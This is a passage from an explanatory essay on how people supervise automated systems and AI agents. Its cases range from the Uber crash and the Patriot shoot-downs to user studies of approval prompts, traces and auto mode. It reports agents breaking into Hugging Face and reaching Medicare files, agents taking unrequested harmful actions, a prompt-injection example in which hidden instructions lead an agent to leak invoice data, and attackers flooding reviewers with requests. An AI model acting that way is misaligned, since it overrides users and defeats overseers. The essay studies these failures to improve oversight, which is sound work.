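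As Uber had designed the system, an alert could not have come early enough for the operator to prevent the collision. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had signalled that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. One response in a different situation is thin evidence, but it suggests that she could respond to an alert. Three seconds would have been quick enough if the alert had come when the car first detected the pedestrian. However, the software did not identify the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, so Uber needed an operator who was already watching.

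The company had also made matters worse by adding a delay. Its engineers feared that false alarms would cause violent braking, so in an emergency the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert her when this second began. The delay postponed only the car's response while the pedestrian got closer, whereas a delay before deleting a file postpones the harm itself. Even after the second was up, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not just to reduce the force of the impact.

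Uber had removed two other protections. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on, using 20 variations of how the pedestrian might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before hitting her in the other three.

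Tempe is an imperfect example of the vigilance findings. Mackworth's participants were trying to pay attention, whereas the operator was streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB described this both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of complacency. Some evidence supports the second description. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the preceding year, although supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Anyone running a test programme that depends on constant watching has to expect that some operators will stop watching.

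### Patriot, 2003: failures to understand

Patriot is a US air-defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Hawley, who worked on the system for decades as an Army psychologist, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the operator on the loop. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

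During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that a missile that homes in on radar was coming straight at them. Patriot's criteria for identifying such missiles were broad enough to cover those from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them.

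The battery's crew checked for the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault the aircrew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. Most of its communications equipment was still coming from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through another battery and little information about what else was in the air.

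The crew noticed the track, had about a minute to decide, and had an effective way to act. But they didn't understand what they were looking at, and their training made the decision worse. It had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile, so the crew had no obviously safe response, such as braking is for a driver.

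It is unclear whether this crew was in the loop or on it. The British summary says the crew launched the missile, which suggests they had to authorise it, but the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic. The failure is the same in either case, because a crew who believe the display will approve the shot or let it go ahead. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the crew acted within existing procedures and rules of engagement.

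The second shoot-down, of a US Navy F/A-18, happened after commanders tried to give themselves more control. Hawley explains that they put the launchers on standby, so Patriot could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the engagement ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target with its own seeker and found the jet.

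The order removed the gate and left only the switch, a chance to abort the missile in flight. The officer misunderstood what his order would do because he either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He also misjudged the threat, as did others. The Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. The details about standby and automatic mode come from Hawley's personal account, not an official report, although he led the Army's later study of how Patriot operators performed.

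These errors occurred in a system that was extremely reliable by one measure. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and only nine engagements of enemy missiles, and estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two shoot-downs. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, notes that two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. A crew could watch accurate classifications for weeks, but when Patriot indicated that they should fire, the chance of a mistake was far higher than that experience suggested.

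The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The crew has that minute to intervene, and what happens in the preceding hours determines how much of it they must spend working out what is going on.

More human control would have weakened Patriot's defense against missiles. Patriot fired at all nine enemy missiles that threatened defended areas, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. The board considered automatic operation necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a war with many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles, and it called for more operator control. After the second shoot-down, the US Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often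 arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

### Finding out days later

The crews in Tempe and Iraq had seconds or a minute to intervene. People supervising software agents can take days or weeks just to notice what an agent has done. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. In August, OpenAI learned that an agent had gained access to Australian Medicare files on 18 June, at least six weeks earlier.

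Neither incident tested a live supervisor. The dates record when OpenAI connected each event with its agents, so they do not show how quickly a person watching the agents would have noticed, or whether that person could have stopped them. They do show that a long period for undoing an action can still be too short. If a problem took six weeks to discover, the file agent's thirty-day bin would already have been emptied. No period would be long enough for a leak of private data, because it can't be undone once someone has read the data.

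The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has described a case in which a human maintainer prevented harm by rejecting malicious code. Proposed code normally has no effect on a software project until a maintainer accepts it. This maintainer was therefore in the loop, with no deadline after which the code would go in anyway. The case shows that human review can work when the person has time and the default is safe, but one rejection isn't enough to estimate how often maintainers miss such code.

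### Listing the failures in advance

Engineers can use hazard analysis to look for these failures before an accident. They start from an outcome they want to prevent and work back through the events that could cause it. *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems* (Michael Vierhauser and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to small drones, also called small uncrewed aerial systems (sUAS). It focuses on hazards in the interaction between the person and the machine, which an analysis of the drone's parts alone can miss.

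The five steps offer one way to organise such a list. Suppose one operator supervises several drones that are searching a river for a missing person, and one of them begins to descend towards a boat. A designer could ask about failures like these:

| Step | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Notice | The warning appears while the operator is watching another drone's video |
| Understand | The map shows where the drone was ten seconds ago |
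| Decide | She does not know whether she may abort the search without permission |
| Act | She sends the command to the wrong drone |
| Take effect | The radio link drops before the command arrives |

The designer can then estimate how much time each failure would use up. If the drone is eight seconds from hitting the boat, a map with a ten-second delay will show it as safe until after the collision. A one-second delay might be acceptable.

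Combinations of settings and commands matter as much as single faults. The standby setting, the automatic mode and the order to make the launchers ready each had a sensible purpose, but together they caused the launch of a missile the officer had not meant to fire. A hazard analysis would need to cover what each command does in every mode, including modes the person giving it may have forgotten about.

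Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a general-purpose agent might take, which limits what a hazard analysis can establish about the agent itself. The ways supervision can fail are easier to list, because an unread message or a late stop command will defeat an intervention whatever the agent is doing.

A list of a system's known weaknesses helps only if someone acts on it. Hawley found that operational tests had already exposed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully correct it and crew training did not cover it. In Tempe, Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalking pedestrians, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them, but the software still had no provision for jaywalkers.

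## What supervisors need to see and practise

An administrator who gets a message from the file agent after an hour away has to learn what the agent has been doing, why it contacted her about this action, and what will happen if she allows or stops it. She also needs enough skill to recognise a bad deletion when the alert describes one.

### A poor alert and a good one

Suppose she told the agent to clear out duplicates but keep every signed contract, and it now proposes to delete a folder. A poor alert might read:

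> **The file agent needs your approval**
> Delete the folder "Old drafts"?
> Reason: these files are duplicates and are no longer needed.
> [Allow] [Deny]

The reason comes from the agent, and it is wrong about one file. A better alert for the same deletion would be:

> **Delete the folder "Old drafts" (212 files)?**
> You asked at 13:50: "Clear out duplicates. Keep every signed contract."
> Effect: 211 files have an identical copy elsewhere. One has no copy: "Harlow lease, signed.pdf". [Open file] [See comparison]
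> Why you got this alert: the deletion covers more than 50 files.
> If you allow it: you can restore the files for 30 days.
> If you stop it: the folder stays, and the agent moves on to the next one.
> If you do not answer by 15:10: the deletion goes ahead.
> [Allow] [Delete only the 211 copies] [Stop] [Stop, and never delete from this folder]

The second alert shows her instruction beside the effect and leaves the judgement to her, since she may know that the lease expired years ago. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, recommends that tools distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. The last two buttons follow that recommendation.

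### How much a better alert helps

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a similar prompt. They studied actions that look harmless in isolation. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent later asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

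Their prompt shows the user's exact instruction, the specific file and the recipient. It also describes the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one, with links to the recorded events. Separate software records the agent's tool calls and tracks which files were used in producing others, so the prompt doesn't rely on the agent's description of its work.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four prompts to make 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests:

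| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

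Most of the improvement came from adding information. Reorganising the same facts accounted for the last eight points, but that effect is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, it could plausibly range from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either layout.

The fullest prompt took 17 seconds longer than the shortest and led people to refuse about 6 more harmless requests in every 100. If a harmful action takes 2,000 minutes to repair and refusing a harmless one wastes ten, as in earlier examples, the fullest prompt saves time overall when more than about one request in 700 is harmful. This assumes that people would stay as alert when harm is that rare, which the experiment could not test because half of its requests were harmful.

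A prompt of this kind also depends on the software detecting the violation. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89 per cent of 120 violations, and a reviewer would have had no warning about the rest.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

Many agents instead show a trace, a running account of their plans and actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people could find mistakes in the traces of Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent operates a web browser. Its three studies had 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

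In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed two.

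The second study compared three summaries of a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the cited text and 65 per cent with the specification. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

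For the third study, the researchers linked a specification to the full trace and compared this new interface with the standard trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong. The counts below follow from the percentages and averages in the paper:

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (of 48) | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
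| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants caught errors faster with the new interface, but they caught no more of them. They made two more correct judgements with it because nobody rejected a right answer. With the standard trace, participants were less sure of the answers they wrongly accepted than of those they rightly accepted, so their doubt was a useful reason to look again. That difference disappeared with the new interface. Participants wrongly accepted only 11 answers with each interface, so the size of the effect could easily change in a larger study.

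Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green ticks beside the requirements contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand but based them on the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete still got a tick. The prompt in the invoice study used independent records. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that independent records made the difference, but the food order shows why they matter, since a clearer layout of the agent's log would still have listed three items.

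### Three months of reviewing

Those experiments lasted an hour or less per person, but supervision can be a regular part of someone's job. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who reviewed an AI assistant used by 159 statistics students. One researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings, and the team ran workshops after 6 and 12 weeks.

At the first workshop, tutors described the reviewing as "boring" and "tedious". One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because the point of the job was to help students. Others enjoyed finding a fault they expected to get fixed, or learned something about their own teaching.

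In week 9, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save one for later, share one with other tutors, message the student, and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions in response to the tutors' earlier complaints, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

The tutors most valued the filter and the page for sharing conversations. In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. But they still had doubts about whether their feedback mattered, and they disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor had criticised a behaviour in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can expose such conflicts but cannot settle them, because someone responsible for the assistant has to set the standard.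 An alert has the same limitation. The administrator can check a deletion against the instruction "keep every signed contract", but not against "tidy up the drive".

The study measured how the work felt to tutors, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught, so it does not show whether the filter improved supervision. Tutors used the filter to find more stimulating conversations and may have left mistakes in the dull ones unread.

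The study covered eight tutors and about three weeks on the new interface, with no comparison group, so its findings apply best to similar jobs, where people review large numbers of logs afterwards. A drone operator, by contrast, can see at once whether her intervention worked but has only seconds to make it.

### Whether supervision erodes skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" for two reasons. First, the design of these systems leaves a typical user doing her own work with the agent while also approving its actions, following its output and anticipating the consequences, and under that load she falls back on quick judgements. Second, the more work she hands over, the less she practises it over time, and the worse she becomes at recognising when the agent has done it badly.

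Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not claim to have observed it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries that are even harder to question.

Much of the evidence cited for skill loss comes from people who used AI as an aid. One EEG study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that could mean only that the task took less effort. A colonoscopy study from Poland is more direct, because it measured doctors' performance without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of unassisted examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent in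 the three months after. The study had no randomised comparison, so changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence of skill loss.

Critics could reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to follow as they happen. A stronger reply comes from a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

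| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group. In an earlier study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues reported that doctors who trained with AI later performed better examinations, but they studied only six doctors.

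The Norwegian result weakens the claim that skill loss is inevitable, but it does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, close to the Polish result. The colonoscopy results may also understate the risk for people who supervise agents, because a doctor using AI still handles the instrument and examines the bowel, while the administrator might not sort a folder herself for months.

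New staff may never learn the work. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the industry analyst Fern Halper raises this concern about call centres, where AI takes over junior employees' work and people get only the difficult cases. She gives her opinion without data. The Norwegian trial cannot show whether new staff fail to learn, because every doctor in it had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies.

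### Tests, practice and the freedom to stop

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty remedies but do not test them. Some change how the supervisor makes a decision. For instance, before she sees the agent's recommendation, the administrator might record whether she would delete a folder. Others change how an employer organises and checks the work.

One of these is the planted test case, a known error that software slips into the supervisor's queue to see whether she catches it. Airports do the same when they project images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If she misses several planted errors, she has probably stopped reading closely. Planted cases also measure her catch rate, which is hard to estimate from real dangers because they are usually too rare. Twenty planted cases give a rough estimate. If she catches 16, her true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 58 and 92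 per cent, well above the 39 per cent break-even rate in the auto mode example.

The software must block the planted action whatever the supervisor answers, and the tests need to resemble real dangers closely enough that she cannot tell them apart. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could turn such monitoring into surveillance, and that people may optimise for whatever is measured. A supervisor whose bonus depends on her catch rate could stop every action, so the employer would have to count her false alarms too.

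Rotation moves people between tasks, or between working with and without the agent. The evidence for it is indirect. Mackworth's participants missed more signals after the first half-hour, which suggests that anyone who watches continuously needs regular relief. The case for rotation is weaker for a supervisor who waits for alerts, because she has no long watch to tire her and each handover brings in someone who knows less about what the agent has been doing.

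Periods of manual work address skill loss more directly. Half a day every two weeks would take 5 per cent of the administrator's time. In the navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people who kept partial control coped better when the automation failed, which gives this approach some support. The experiment doesn't show how much practice a supervisor needs to keep her skills over several years. An employer could investigate this by scoring the manual sessions and comparing the results over time, as the Norwegian trial did with unassisted examinations.

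None of this helps if the supervisor is afraid to press the stop button. Dan Leiva, a consultant whom TechTarget interviewed, says that people will not press it if they are penalised for it. He cites no study, but a simple calculation supports him. Using the earlier figures, a needless stop loses ten minutes and a harmful action loses 2,000, so the supervisor should stop any action with more than about a 1 in 200 chance of harm. If she fears a reprimand, and a needless stop feels as bad to her as losing 200 minutes, she will hold back until the chance reaches about 1 in 11. A better alert will not change that, because she already understands the risk.

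Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and that nobody supervise an agent if they benefit from approving its work. Many users of software agents do benefit, because the agent they supervise is doing their own job.

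## Whether it works better than approving every action

On-the-loop supervision could be better than approving every action because the work finishes sooner, more tasks succeed, fewer actions cause harm, or people spend less effort. It may bring some of these gains without the others. For example, an administrator who stops approving every rename will get her shared drive sorted sooner, but she may lose more signed contracts.

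Hobbs and Li argue for human-on-the-loop supervision mainly on grounds of speed. Researchers who study agents on websites and office tasks mostly measure task success and human effort. Anthropic makes the broadest claims, which are about its own product. When it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it reported more finished code, less harm and fewer interruptions.

### Direct comparisons are rare and disagree

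Few researchers have properly compared the two kinds of supervision. A proper test would have people supervise the same system on the same tasks, with some approving every action and others stepping in only when needed.

Two of the experiments that come close to testing this comparison used simulated drones. In the first, which Heath Ruff and colleagues published in 2002, one operator controlled several remotely operated vehicles in a search for targets. Operators performed better when the system needed their consent before acting than when it went ahead unless they objected.

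*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports a more mixed result. Each operator managed four armed drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. The researchers compared four levels of automated support. At the highest level, the system acted unless the operator objected. This level gave the best performance on several measures, but drones also destroyed more friendly targets. Operators at this level showed signs of automation bias, a tendency to accept whatever the computer proposes.

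The levels also differed in what the operators saw, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in results came from letting the system act by default. The worst results came from a level that displayed predictions of busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. Operators with this display tried to perfect the whole schedule and became overwhelmed.

The closest test with software agents is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan notes that comparative evidence was lacking. In the experiment, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, and a second had a model review each action. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for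 spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This arrangement was a mixture, because the agent took some actions by itself and waited for approval on others.

| Design | Average prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 18.0 | about 60% |
| A model reviews every action | – | about 54% |
| The person's own rules decide when to ask | 10.9 | about 40% |

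The percentages in the last column follow from Yan's counts and the reported differences between groups. The 20-point gap between the first and third groups could plausibly be from 8 to 32. The gap between the first two groups is too small to mean much in an experiment of this size.

The people who wrote rules did worst, mainly because they approved overreaching actions when prompted. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of these actions reached them as prompts, and they approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

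This result is weak evidence against the idea that people examine each request more carefully when they get fewer of them. A drop from 18 prompts to 11 is small compared with a drop from hundreds to a handful, and people who have just written rules may feel they've already dealt with the danger. The rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes people spent writing them.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

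Anthropic ran a much larger coding study, with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it.

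The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of these commands. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures give the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed every command the classifier let through, the number of blocked commands would have risen only from 937 to 943.

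Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval requests. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how the vendor decided when the command would appear. If the vendor didn't choose the moment at random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

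With so many testers, the 13.6 per cent figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. It is less clear how well the figure applies to ordinary work. A command that would wipe a company's server does no damage in a test environment, so some testers may have seen no reason to refuse it. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

The 13.6 per cent figure isn't a general measure of human reviewers, because a reviewer's catch rate depends on how common dangerous actions are and what the prompt shows. In Yan's experiment, the people who approved every action blocked about 60 per cent of the overreaching ones, but they answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of those were for actions they should have refused. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused between 45 and 76 per cent of the harmful requests, depending on the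 prompt.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the study to explain a change that lets the product run longer without stopping. This doesn't mean the company miscounted, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, especially as the announcement doesn't list the commands that testers saw.

A larger limitation here is that the study compared a person with a classifier, and nobody in it supervised on the loop. The result is good evidence that tired people approving every command can offer very little protection. But it doesn't show how well those people would have done if they had reviewed only the commands the classifier flagged as dangerous.

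### Evidence from real coding sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 per cent of flagged sessions in auto mode.

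These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones. Serious unrequested harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have been slightly more dangerous. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the published percentages.

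Users also chose which mode to use, since auto mode was optional at the time. They could turn it on for routine work and keep manual approval for changes to live systems. Anthropic advised users to review such changes themselves, and following that advice would have made manual sessions look more dangerous even if both modes protected users equally well.

The evidence on speed has similar problems. According to Anthropic, auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs". The announcement doesn't define "ship", which could mean submitting the proposed code changes or having a colleague accept them into the project. It also doesn't explain how the company allowed for differences between people who adopted auto mode and those who didn't. Heavy users may be more likely to adopt it, and they would produce more PRs anyway.

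Anthropic's other main argument is that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which it takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex. This is plausible, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. Users who reject 3 per cent would turn down 300. Those 300 could include all 20 dangerous actions or none of them. An experiment with planted commands is more useful than the approval rate because it can show how many of the dangerous actions users reject.

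Users treat plans very differently from individual actions. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may prefer another approach. But they show that people will disagree with the agent when it asks about something they have a view on.

This fits with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 sessions and estimates that people make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. A developer who knows exactly what she wants built may have no opinion on the 40th shell command. If she approved the plan and then supervised the work on the loop, she would be judging the kind of decisions she already makes. Approving the plan would not protect her if the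 agent departed from it, so she would still need another safeguard.

Many people also avoid manual approval. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. If a company requires approval for every action, many of its developers may end up with no supervision. A fair comparison has to include those developers as well as the ones who read every prompt.

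### How attentive a called supervisor has to be

Nobody has yet measured the same people approving everything and then answering calls from a good trigger. Simple algebra can at least show what the second arrangement needs in order to be safer. Take three quantities:

- c_all is the share of dangerous actions a person stops when she approves every action.
- r is the share of dangerous actions that the trigger finds.
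- c_flag is the share she stops among the dangerous actions that the trigger sends her.

If she approves everything, she stops a share c_all of the dangerous actions. If the system calls her, she can stop only what the trigger finds, so the share is r × c_flag. Assuming that each flagged action waits for her answer, calling her is safer when:

c_flag > c_all / r

This illustration uses r = 0.83, which corresponds to auto mode's 17 per cent miss rate. The last two catch rates in the first column are hypothetical, and the rest come from other studies.

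| Catch rate when approving everything | Catch rate needed on flagged actions |
|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts) | 6.0% |
| 13.6% (all of Anthropic's testers) | 16.4% |
| 60% (the group in Yan's study that approved everything) | 72% |
| 83% | 100% |
| 90% | Impossible |

A weak reviewer needs to improve only slightly for on-the-loop supervision to match approving every action. If a reviewer who checks every action catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, on-the-loop supervision can't match that, because even a perfect reviewer would stop only the 83 per cent that the trigger finds. The table combines studies with different people, tasks and dangers, so it illustrates the formula but doesn't predict any real system's performance. The uncertainty in auto mode's miss rate alone could put the second row's threshold anywhere between 15 and 19 per cent.

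A trigger that calls a person to review only some actions can improve safety only if she reviews those actions better than she would when approving every one. Anthropic's testers blocked 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode also blocked, or 14.6 per cent. If they had seen only those 937 commands and behaved the same way, they would have stopped 137 commands instead of 143, losing six that they had caught.

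There are reasons to expect that she would. In the earlier example, auto mode would flag about 57 of 10,000 actions, and she would see prompts only for those. If she stayed as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in their sessions, she would catch 17 per cent of the flagged dangers, just above the 16.4 per cent threshold.

She could also spend longer on each prompt, which may matter more. Suppose approving every action leaves her time only for short descriptions like those in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where people caught 45 per cent of the harmful requests. People caught 76 per cent when the prompts were organised around the consequence. If the trigger leaves her time for prompts like that, she would catch about 63 per cent of all dangerous actions (0.83 × 76), since the trigger misses one in six. On these figures, calling her only when the trigger fires is clearly safer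 than having her approve everything.

Yan's third group saw fewer prompts and still approved more of the overreaching actions, which is evidence against this. False alarms could also wear a supervisor down, since about 40 of the 57 flagged actions would be harmless. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that each escalation uses up. In Turan's model, asking about more actions helps up to a point and then does harm, and an attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. Turan presents these modelling results as grounds for a study with real people.

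The inequality covers only safety, but which arrangement is better overall also depends on how much time each takes. Suppose the supervisor needs five seconds to approve an action, so 10,000 approvals take about 14 hours. Answering 57 calls at two minutes each takes her just under two hours, which saves about 12. Suppose also that she catches 5 per cent of the dangerous actions she sees in either arrangement. Approving every action then stops one of the 20 dangerous actions on average, and calling her stops 0.83. If each accident takes 2,000 minutes to repair, calling her adds less than six hours of repairs on average. That is less than the 12 hours it saves, so calling her is better on balance even though it is slightly less safe.

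If she catches 60 per cent of the dangerous actions she sees either way, having her approve every action stops 12 of them, while calling her stops about 10. The two extra accidents take up 67 hours, far more than the 12 she saves. Approving every action would therefore be the better choice for a reviewer who could keep up a 60 per cent catch rate through 10,000 prompts. The practical case against it depends on the belief that almost no reviewer can do this.

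An organisation can also let the software block whatever it flags without asking anyone, as auto mode usually does. c_flag is then effectively 1, so the share of dangerous actions stopped is r. The supervisor mainly overrules false alarms, which makes the system more useful, but she may also release something dangerous.

### Task success and human effort

Most experiments on people and agents working together measure what a person adds to an agent that would otherwise work alone, and have no condition in which a person approves every action. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use professional software, describes two ways of involving an expert. In one, the expert watches and takes over if the agent makes a serious mistake. In the other, the agent asks for help when it is unsure. Both let the agent act by default, so comparing them can't show whether either is better than step-by-step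 approval.

Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025), in *COWPILOT*, built a browser tool that is a clear example of on-the-loop supervision. The agent highlights the next step it intends to take and explains why. If the person doesn't object within five seconds, the step goes ahead. The person can also pause the agent, do part of the task by hand and then let it resume. Ou and colleagues tested this on 27 web tasks, with three of the researchers acting as the users:

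| | Tasks completed | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

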